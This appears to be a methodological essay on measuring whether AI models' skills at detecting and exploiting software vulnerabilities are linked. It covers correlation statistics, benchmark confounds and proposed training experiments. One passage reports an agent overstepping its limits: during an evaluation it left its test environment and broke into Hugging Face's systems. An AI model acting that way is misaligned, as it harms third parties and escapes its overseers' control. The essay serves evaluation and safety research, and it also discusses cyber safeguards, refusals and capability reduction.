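The AI judge, which decides whether an agent used the intended bug, seems to be accurate. In 58 cases that human experts had also checked, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them every time, and one based on Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. Both times it disagreed, the Opus judge had wrongly accepted an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Opus judge graded Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it made this type of error at the same rate as in the check, 2 out of 28 cases, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrongly counted.

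Published percentages don't always make the counting rule clear. GPT-5.5's 120 successes are 13.4% of the original 898 bugs, and its 210 flags are 23.4%. OpenAI's figure of 25.95% is closer to the flag percentage, so it may count exploits of other flaws, or the model may have had more time.

Some agents may leave the test environment. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation on ExploitGym, an agent trying to solve the benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A captured flag would not show whether an agent had taken such a shortcut, so testers should keep a full record of each attempt.

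### A checklist for testers

| Factor | Fix across both tests | Vary | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Model version, reasoning setting and tools | At least two scaffolds for each model, on both skills | The full configuration and the service supplying the model |
| Prior exposure | The set of bugs | Bugs from before and after the models' training cutoffs | When each bug report and exploit became public |
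| Time and attempts | Number of attempts and limits on time, turns and money | A longer limit on a random sample | The time of each success and which runs reached the limit |
| Refusals and early stopping | Safety filters and the rule for continuing | Runs with and without a prompt to continue | Every refusal, early stop and stated reason |
| Target | The definition of success | Mitigations on and off, and several types of software | Which flaw the agent found and which it exploited |

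## Allowing for general coding ability

Even a test that follows this checklist will probably show a correlation between detection and exploitation scores, because stronger models do better at almost everything. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated only because both increase with age. General ability could explain the correlation between detection and exploitation in the same way.

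Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.68 for pairs from different subjects, not much lower than the 0.79 for pairs from the same subject. CyberChainBench's rank correlation of 0.77 between detecting and exploiting flaws in smart contracts is therefore about what we would expect from any two tests of language models. The comparison is slightly skewed, because some of Epoch AI's benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test, which raises Epoch AI's correlations.

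### Calculating a rank correlation

To calculate a rank correlation, number the models from best to worst on each test and give tied models the average of the places they share. The rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. When there are few ties, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The table shows the calculation for ExploitBench's nine models in the plain scaffold, ranked by the number of V8 bugs they triggered and by the number on which they reached the engine level.

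| Model | Triggered | Rank | Engine level | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 1 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 2 | 13 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
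| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 0.90

With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.98.

ExploitBench shows models the repair, so this is not a correlation between detection and exploitation. The correlation is also inflated, because the two counts come from the same attempts on the same bugs and a model normally has to trigger a bug before it can take it further. If every model took exactly half of its triggered bugs to the engine level, the rank correlation would be 1 even though the models were equally good at getting past a crash.

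One way to reduce this problem is to compare the number of bugs each model triggered with the share of those bugs it took to the engine level. The rank correlation is then 0.88, so models that trigger more bugs also tend to get further with them, and the overlap between the counts is not the only reason they agree. But Haiku's share is based on only five bugs and MiniMax's on six.

The rank correlation between triggering bugs and achieving code execution is very different, at 0.55. Only Mythos Preview achieved code execution, so the other eight models share an average rank of 5.5. With so many ties, the shortcut formula is inaccurate (it gives 0.65), so 0.55 is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. It is the highest possible value when eight of nine models tie, and it reflects only that Mythos Preview also triggered the most bugs, which would happen by chance one time in nine. Without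 Mythos Preview, all the remaining code execution scores are zero and the correlation is undefined. The correlation between triggering bugs and reaching the engine level depends less on one model, falling only to 0.85 without Mythos Preview.

### Taking general ability out

Partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree among models with the same general ability. Let r(D,E) be the correlation between detection and exploitation, and let r(D,G) and r(E,G) be their correlations with general ability. The partial correlation is

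(r(D,E) − r(D,G) × r(E,G)) / √((1 − r(D,G)²) × (1 − r(E,G)²))

The product r(D,G) × r(E,G) is the correlation that detection and exploitation would have if only general ability linked them. Subtracting it leaves the part that general ability doesn't explain, and dividing by the denominator rescales the result to between −1 and 1.

As an invented example, suppose that detection and exploitation have a correlation of 0.90, and that their correlations with general ability are 0.90 and 0.85. General ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The partial correlation is

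(0.90 − 0.765) / √(0.19 × 0.2775) ≈ 0.59

This looks like a fairly strong link between the two skills. With nine models, however, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.20 to 0.91, so the link could be anything from weakly negative to nearly perfectly positive. The same result from 50 models would have an interval of about 0.37 to 0.75.

The partial correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If both skills correlated at 0.95 with general ability, it would drop from 0.59 to about −0.03.

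This makes CyberChainBench's correlation of 0.77 between detection and exploitation scores hard to interpret. If each score has a correlation of 0.73 with general ability, which is typical between two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, the partial correlation after controlling for general ability is 0.51. If each has a correlation of 0.90, the median between Epoch AI's general index and its component benchmarks, the partial correlation is −0.21. A researcher could narrow this range by comparing the ten agents' results with their models' scores on general tests.

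Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used partial correlation to compare tests of how safely AI agents behave. They ranked models on each safety test and on general knowledge, used the knowledge ranks to predict the safety ranks, and then correlated the prediction errors from different safety tests. They estimated that they could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more with 19 models. The invented result of 0.59 would be too small to detect reliably even with twice as many models as ExploitBench tested.

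The same study shows that unadjusted correlations can be misleading when they come from a small group of models. Two of the safety tests appeared to conflict among the first seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. When Wang and colleagues picked seven of those 18 at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction about a quarter of the time.

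### Research on a general factor

Calculating a partial correlation requires a measure of general ability. Researchers often derive one from the benchmark scores by finding their first principal component, the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation between models. Factor analysis, a related method, estimates an underlying ability that would explain why the scores are correlated.

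Studies from 2025 and 2026 consistently find one large general factor but disagree about its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, but up to three factors were larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the first component explained only about half of the variation.

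Part of the general factor reflects progress over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. It still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the average improvement with release date. A researcher could remove the same trend from detection and exploitation scores without any other test results. Release date is an imperfect guide to ability, though, because a small model released today may be weaker than a large one from last year.

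Epoch AI's second component may also matter for cybersecurity. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks with tools but relatively poor at maths and vision. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the highest scores. The component was only borderline significant, but if it is real, scores on two cyber tests could correlate just because both tests involve long sessions with tools, and controlling for general ability would not remove that correlation.

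Scores on two tests can also be correlated beyond what the general factor explains. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found this for GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult tests of knowledge. Models that did better on one than their general ability predicted tended to do better than predicted on the other too. A specific link between detecting vulnerabilities and exploiting them would produce the same pattern.

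These findings build on earlier work. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, and in 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation among 591 models. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) found that a few components explained most of the differences between models and that each could be matched to a topic such as reasoning or coding. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis with 32 benchmarks and found that five components explained about 97% of the variation but did not match clear topics. *Safetywashing* (2024) argued that apparent progress in AI safety may partly be progress in general ability.

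### A general factor in cybersecurity

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that one component explained 95% of the variation. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, rating the severity of vulnerabilities and identifying attackers from reports. None required models to find bugs in a codebase or write exploits.

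The 95% may also reflect differences in difficulty between tasks rather than a general ability. Berriche and colleagues describe a matrix with tasks as rows and models as columns, in which they standardised each column. If they analysed it in that form, a large first component means that the same tasks tend to be hard for all the models. It doesn't necessarily mean that models that do well on one task also do well on the others, as a general ability would imply.

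Other results in the study suggest that the tasks agree much less than you would expect from the 95% figure. Two tests of rating vulnerabilities ranked the models quite differently, as did two tests of identifying attackers. Kendall's τ-b, another measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.29 for the first pair and 0.24 for the second. Berriche and colleagues attribute these differences largely to incompatible scoring rules.

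A better study would give the same models several detection tests, several exploitation tests and a range of unrelated tests. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a suitable method, the bifactor model, which splits each score into a general part and a part specific to one benchmark. For this question, the specific part would cover all the cyber tests:

score = a × general ability + b × cyber ability + chance

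The researcher estimates a and b for each test. If b is well above zero for both the detection and the exploitation tests, the two skills share something that the unrelated tests don't measure. The model assumes that general ability and cyber ability are uncorrelated, but *AI Cartography* warns that real abilities probably don't separate so neatly.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) did a similar analysis for creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. After the effect of reasoning ability was removed, one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variation. The creative tests therefore share more than reasoning, although they might also share a general skill such as writing. A study of cyber tests would similarly need to remove more than one kind of general ability.

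### Choosing the measure

The measure of general ability must not include the tests the researcher is comparing. If it is the average of a model's standardised detection and exploitation scores, a model that scores above its average on one test scores below it by the same amount on the other, so the partial correlation between the two tests is always −1.

Adding other tests weakens this effect but does not remove it. When Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks, the average correlation between the remaining scores was −0.24. Krakauer interprets the pattern of these correlations as evidence that models specialise beneath their general ability. The average alone is no evidence of that, because removing a component to which five tests contribute equally makes the average correlation about −1/4 by arithmetic alone. The differences between individual pairs are more informative.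 For example, competition maths and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59.

Epoch AI publishes a general index built from 41 benchmarks and a separate score for software engineering. A researcher could control for the general index after checking that neither cyber test is among its benchmarks. Controlling for the software engineering score instead would show whether detection and exploitation share anything beyond coding skill, but it would also remove the effect of understanding code, which is the most obvious reason for the two skills to go together. Controlling for the general index leaves more of that effect in. Reporting both results would be useful, because a link that disappears only when the researcher controls for coding skill probably comes from coding skill.

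General tests also have to be hard enough to separate the models. Krakauer estimates that scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, level off at about 94%. The strongest models all score about the same on it, so adjusting for MMLU would change their results very little. Exploitation also requires a lot of tool use and planning. Wang and colleagues, who used MMLU and GPQA on models from 2024 and 2025, point out that these tests measure neither.

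### Related models, noise and ties

The interval around a correlation assumes that the models are independent, but four of ExploitBench's nine models come from Anthropic. Those four rank in the same order on triggering and on reaching the engine level, so their rank correlation is 1. Among the five models from other developers, it is 0.72. Lee and Brumley note that Anthropic's larger models generally got further. If these models have similar training and differ mainly in size, they are closer to one independent observation than to four.

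A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole developers instead of individual models. Wang and colleagues did so when they correlated a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks with a test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The partial correlation was 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 across eight developers. Two tests can therefore remain correlated after adjustment for general knowledge, but these two were likely to agree because both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

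Random errors, like those in EVMbench's Exploit scores, pull a correlation towards zero by an amount that depends on how reliable the scores are. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences instead of chance. The correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of detection × reliability of exploitation)

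For example, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as about 0.51 if the two measures had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. ExploitBench's results also vary by chance. When a model reached the engine level on a bug at least once, it did so in only about 60 to 80% of its attempts on that bug.

Errors in the measure of general ability have the opposite effect, inflating the partial correlation between detection and exploitation. Suppose that each skill has a correlation of 0.95 with true general ability and the two are not linked in any other way. Their correlation with each other is then about 0.90, and adjusting for true general ability would reduce it to zero. If the measure of general ability has a reliability of 0.8, its correlation with each skill is only about 0.85, and the partial correlation is about 0.65. A researcher might then mistake noise in the general test for a specific link between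 the skills.

Some errors affect the same model on many tests, which makes them look like low general ability. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4, an open model from Google, often failed to give answers in the format the graders expected. When they corrected for such problems, the model rose three to seven places out of ten on all eight benchmarks. If two cyber tests had this fault, Gemma-4's scores would be too low on both, and the results would appear to agree about its ability.

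Ceiling and floor effects can also distort partial correlations. In Wang and colleagues' first jailbreak test, half of the models refused every request and so tied at the maximum score. The test's partial correlation with the harmful-task test was 0.50. With three kinds of jailbreak, no model had a perfect score and the partial correlation rose to 0.72.

A correlation can also rest on very little evidence when models all score close to the maximum. All nine ExploitBench models reached the faulty lines on at least 38 of the 41 bugs. Ranking them by this count gives a correlation of 0.67 with triggering the bugs, but five models tie at 41 and three missed only one bug, so one lucky attempt could move a model several places.

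### Whether to remove general ability at all

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's cyber skills to general improvements, which suggests that general ability may be the main reason detection and exploitation skills go together. If so, controlling for it as a nuisance variable, as we have so far, would remove most of the correlation between the two skills. A partial correlation near zero would therefore be consistent with their account.

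Which figure to use depends on whether the question is about prediction or cause. Vocabulary helps predict a child's shoe size, but teaching a child new words won't make their feet grow. Similarly, a high correlation can help predict what a new model will do without showing that one skill produces the other.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Will a model that is better at detection probably be better at exploitation too? | The rank correlation without adjustment |
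| Among equally capable models, are the better detectors also the better exploiters? | The partial correlation |
| Would improving one skill also improve the other? | An experiment that changes a model's training |

A government deciding how carefully to test a new model needs to know the overall correlation between detection and exploitation scores. If it is 0.90, a high detection score is a good reason to expect dangerous exploitation skills, even if the partial correlation controlling for general coding ability is zero. Someone trying to build a tool that is good at detection but poor at exploitation would learn more from the partial correlation, because a value near zero would suggest that models of similar general coding ability can be strong at one skill without being strong at the other.

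A general factor doesn't explain why models improve at so many things at once. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, and improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want all of them. Krakauer similarly distinguishes a general factor, as a pattern in test scores, from a general ability that causes the pattern.

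In the contingent world, but not the deep one, a developer could skip the work that improves exploitation and sell a model that finds bugs without writing exploits. Claude Opus 5 is some evidence for each view. It improved at exploitation without cyber-focused training, as we would expect in the deep world. But it wrote fewer exploits than Mythos 5 while finding bugs about as often, which fits the contingent world better. Epoch AI thinks the existence of Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, but points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

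## Changing one skill by training and measuring the other

A developer can learn more about whether detection and exploitation depend on each other by changing a model's training than by comparing finished models. If better detectors are also better exploiters, the reason may be that understanding bugs helps a model exploit them, or that developers train for both skills. Partial correlation can't separate these explanations.

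Suppose a developer makes two copies of one model. The developer trains one copy on thousands of flawed functions like the one in Jamlabel, each with an explanation of the mistake. The developer trains the other copy, the control, on the same amount of ordinary code, because any extra training can change a model. Both copies then take a detection test, an exploitation test and a coding test unrelated to security. The copies started out identical, so any difference in their scores too large to be chance must come from the flawed functions.

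### What the possible results would mean

The table compares the copy trained on detection with the control.

| Detection | Exploitation | Unrelated coding | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Same | Learning to detect bugs also helps a model exploit them |
| Higher | Same | Same | Detection can improve by itself |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | The training raised general ability, so the link between the two skills is still unclear |
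| Higher | Lower | Lower | The training damaged other skills |
| Same | Any | Any | The training didn't improve detection, so the experiment can't answer the question |

If a developer instead removes security data and all three scores fall, the model may just have become worse at coding.

The experiment should also run in the other direction, changing exploitation and measuring detection, because exploitation could depend on detection without the reverse being true. In both directions, the exploitation test has to include a description of the flaw, or better detection alone would raise the exploitation score.

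### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed security data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to release for anyone to download. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model get better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as training progressed. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in mid-training, a stage between initial training on general text and later training on tasks, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed the security data from both stages but kept the general coding tasks.

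Moonshot then ran an in-house exploitation test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with mitigations on. Moonshot also tested a version of the model trained without the cuts, which most developers don't do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

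| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. The smallest test that could produce all four has 21 tasks, and four scores are unlikely to fit that number by coincidence. If the test did have 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the data was removed. Even if the cuts had no effect and the two versions got different results on just two tasks, the released version would fail both one time in four. The drop from 90.5% to 81.0% is therefore weak evidence that the cuts reduced exploitation at all.

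The improvement over Kimi K3 is much too large to be chance. The released model solved ten more tasks than K3, and the version without the data cuts solved twelve more, so most of the improvement didn't need the removed data. Refusals probably don't explain K3's low score either, because NIST reports that British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. In those testers' own evaluation, K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

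This fits Anthropic's view that exploitation skill follows from general improvements, but better coding alone doesn't seem to be enough. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on its test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for the new model. That is an increase of about 24% in the odds of success, while the odds on the exploitation test rose more than eightfold. Moonshot also trained the new model on hundreds of other kinds of task, which may have taught it to plan or to recover from mistakes. The model may also have kept some security knowledge, since Maier mentions no cuts to the initial training on general text.

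The coding scores compare K3.1 Pro with K3, not with the version trained without the cuts, so they can't show whether removing security data made the model worse at coding. Neither Maier nor Constantin gives a separate detection score for any version, so the cuts could have reduced exploitation alone or reduced detection by as much or more.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot justifies releasing the model by arguing that open models help organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at detecting vulnerabilities would be less useful for this. Moonshot could check whether curbing hacking ability weakened detection by giving both versions of the model a detection test and a coding test, with no further training.

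Even those results wouldn't fully separate the two skills, because Moonshot removed security data in general. If both scores fell, it could be because training on exploitation data helps models find vulnerabilities, or because Moonshot also removed the data that taught detection. A developer would have to remove only the exploitation data to tell which explanation was right.

### A small model trained to write exploits

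Researchers can add exploitation data as well as remove it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, collected public vulnerability records and matching exploits from ExploitDB, an online archive. They asked 17 models to draft an exploit from each record, with six levels of information, from a short description to security advisories and related code. They then trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on their cleaned data. The quality of its drafts improved by more than 42.5%, and it rivalled some commercial models when it could also reject weak drafts.

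Another language model graded the drafts on eight criteria covering safety, correctness and reproducibility. A judge that only reads a draft can't confirm that it works. The trained model may have learned to write drafts that look like good exploits without becoming much better at attacking real software. Some of the gain may also come from learning the required format, which was a summary and a piece of code in a fixed structure. Running the original and trained models' drafts against the vulnerable programs would show how much of the gain was real.

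Refusals make the comparison with commercial models harder to interpret, because a small model could beat a stronger one that often refuses. In early tests with simple prompts, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 refused about 40% of exploit requests and GPT-5 refused more than 82%. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were below 10% after small changes to the prompts.

The record described the vulnerability, so the models didn't have to detect it. Chen and colleagues list four contributions, and none is a test of detection. But they have versions of the model from before and after the exploit training, which is most of what a detection experiment would require. Testing both versions on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions would show whether learning to write exploits had made the model better at recognizing flaws.

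### Models trained for detection

The reverse experiment would measure exploitation in a model trained for detection. Dahiya and colleagues' two specialised models come close, but SuperIntel Attack-LLM has no labelling score, so we can't tell how training for attacks affects detection. Small security models such as VulnLLM-R and CyberPal 2.0 would suit the reverse experiment if researchers tested each one alongside its general-purpose base model. However, a small model might fail every realistic exploitation task both before and after training, in which case researchers couldn't tell whether the skills are linked.

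GPT-5.5-Cyber improved on both SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym, but OpenAI built it for security work in general, so the training may have improved each skill separately.

### Anthropic's attempts to hold back cyber skill

While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried to lower the model's cyber skill without lowering its other skills. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". According to The Decoder, the model improved considerably at coding, and its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from Anthropic's test report that the model's cyber skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

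Selective reduction could produce this pattern, but so could training that happened to improve other skills more. Measuring the effect of the reduction efforts would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without them. There is also little evidence that these efforts affected exploitation and detection differently. Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on both in CyberChainBench, and its exploitation score on ExploitGym was low mostly because it gave up early.

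Opus 4.7 also came with safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests. Safeguards limit what users can do with a model without changing what it has learned, so testers need to distinguish the two. Anthropic reports that without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, but with safeguards it performed about the same. A tester who used only the version with safeguards would have missed the improvement.

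The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in writing exploits is stronger evidence that training can separate this skill from finding vulnerabilities, although the two models also differ in general capability. Giving a copy of Opus 5 the offensive training that Anthropic left out would show how much of the gap is due to that training.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. This takes less computation than repeating the training, but the model may still have the knowledge and not use it. A researcher could check by briefly retraining the model on a small amount of the removed material. If the model still has the skill, it should recover it faster than it would learn a new one. An unlearning experiment would need the same three tests as any other, because a lower score on questions about hacking doesn't show that a model has become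 worse at exploiting software.

### The smallest experiment that would answer the question

An experiment that changes each skill separately needs four versions of the same model. Each unit in the table is a fixed amount of training text, and every version gets the same total amount.

| Version | Detection data | Exploitation data | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
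| Exploitation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The detection data would contain vulnerable and repaired code with explanations of the difference, but no attacks. The exploitation data would describe each flaw in one line and focus on the attack, because a full explanation would also teach detection. A developer or government institute that already has such data could run this experiment without releasing any of the four versions.

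The effect of detection data on exploitation is the average of two differences in exploitation scores:

((Detection − Control) + (Both − Exploitation)) / 2

If the control scores 30% on exploitation, the detection version 36%, the exploitation version 50% and the version trained on both 54%, the effect of detection data on exploitation is ((36 − 30) + (54 − 50)) / 2 = 5 percentage points. The same calculation on detection scores, with the two kinds of data swapped, gives the effect of exploitation data on detection.

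The starting model must be able to solve some tasks in both tests. GLM-5.2 in Claude Code exploited fewer than 5% of ExploitGym's bugs, so it would be hard to see its score fall. Smart contracts are more practical because the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.6% on detection and 36.6% on exploitation on CyberChainBench, so both scores have room to rise or fall. The training data would have to come from incidents outside the benchmark, and a positive result would need to be repeated on memory errors before anyone applied it to browsers or operating systems.

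All four versions should take the same tests under the same conditions. It is especially important to include repaired code in the detection test, because a model trained on flawed functions may learn to flag more code whether or not it is flawed. A general test such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives coding agents realistic tasks, would show whether coding skill changed too. Researchers should also count refusals and early stops, since training on attacks may make a model more willing or more persistent without making it more skilled.

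A change of 10 percentage points in exploitation would be large enough to matter. Let δ be that change, and q the share of bugs on which two versions get different results. The number of bugs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 7.84 × (q − δ²) / δ²

With δ = 0.10 and q = 0.25, this gives 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.01 ≈ 188, so about 200 bugs would be enough to compare two versions. Training is also partly random, so the same data can produce a slightly better or worse model. Training each version three times from different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance, and would take 12 training runs.

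Showing that the skills are separate takes more bugs than showing that they are linked. If exploitation didn't change in a comparison on 200 bugs, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −7 to 7 points. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take more than 1,000 bugs. Fewer are needed if training changes detection by a large amount. Suppose detection rises by 20 points and exploitation by 2, with the same 7-point margin of error. The interval then puts the gain in exploitation at 9 points at most, less than half the gain in detection. With all 541 CyberChainBench cases, the margin would shrink to about 4 points and the upper limit to 6, less than a third of the gain in detection.

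A researcher could start with only the control and detection versions. Those six training runs would test whether better detection also improves exploit writing, and no model would be trained on attacks.
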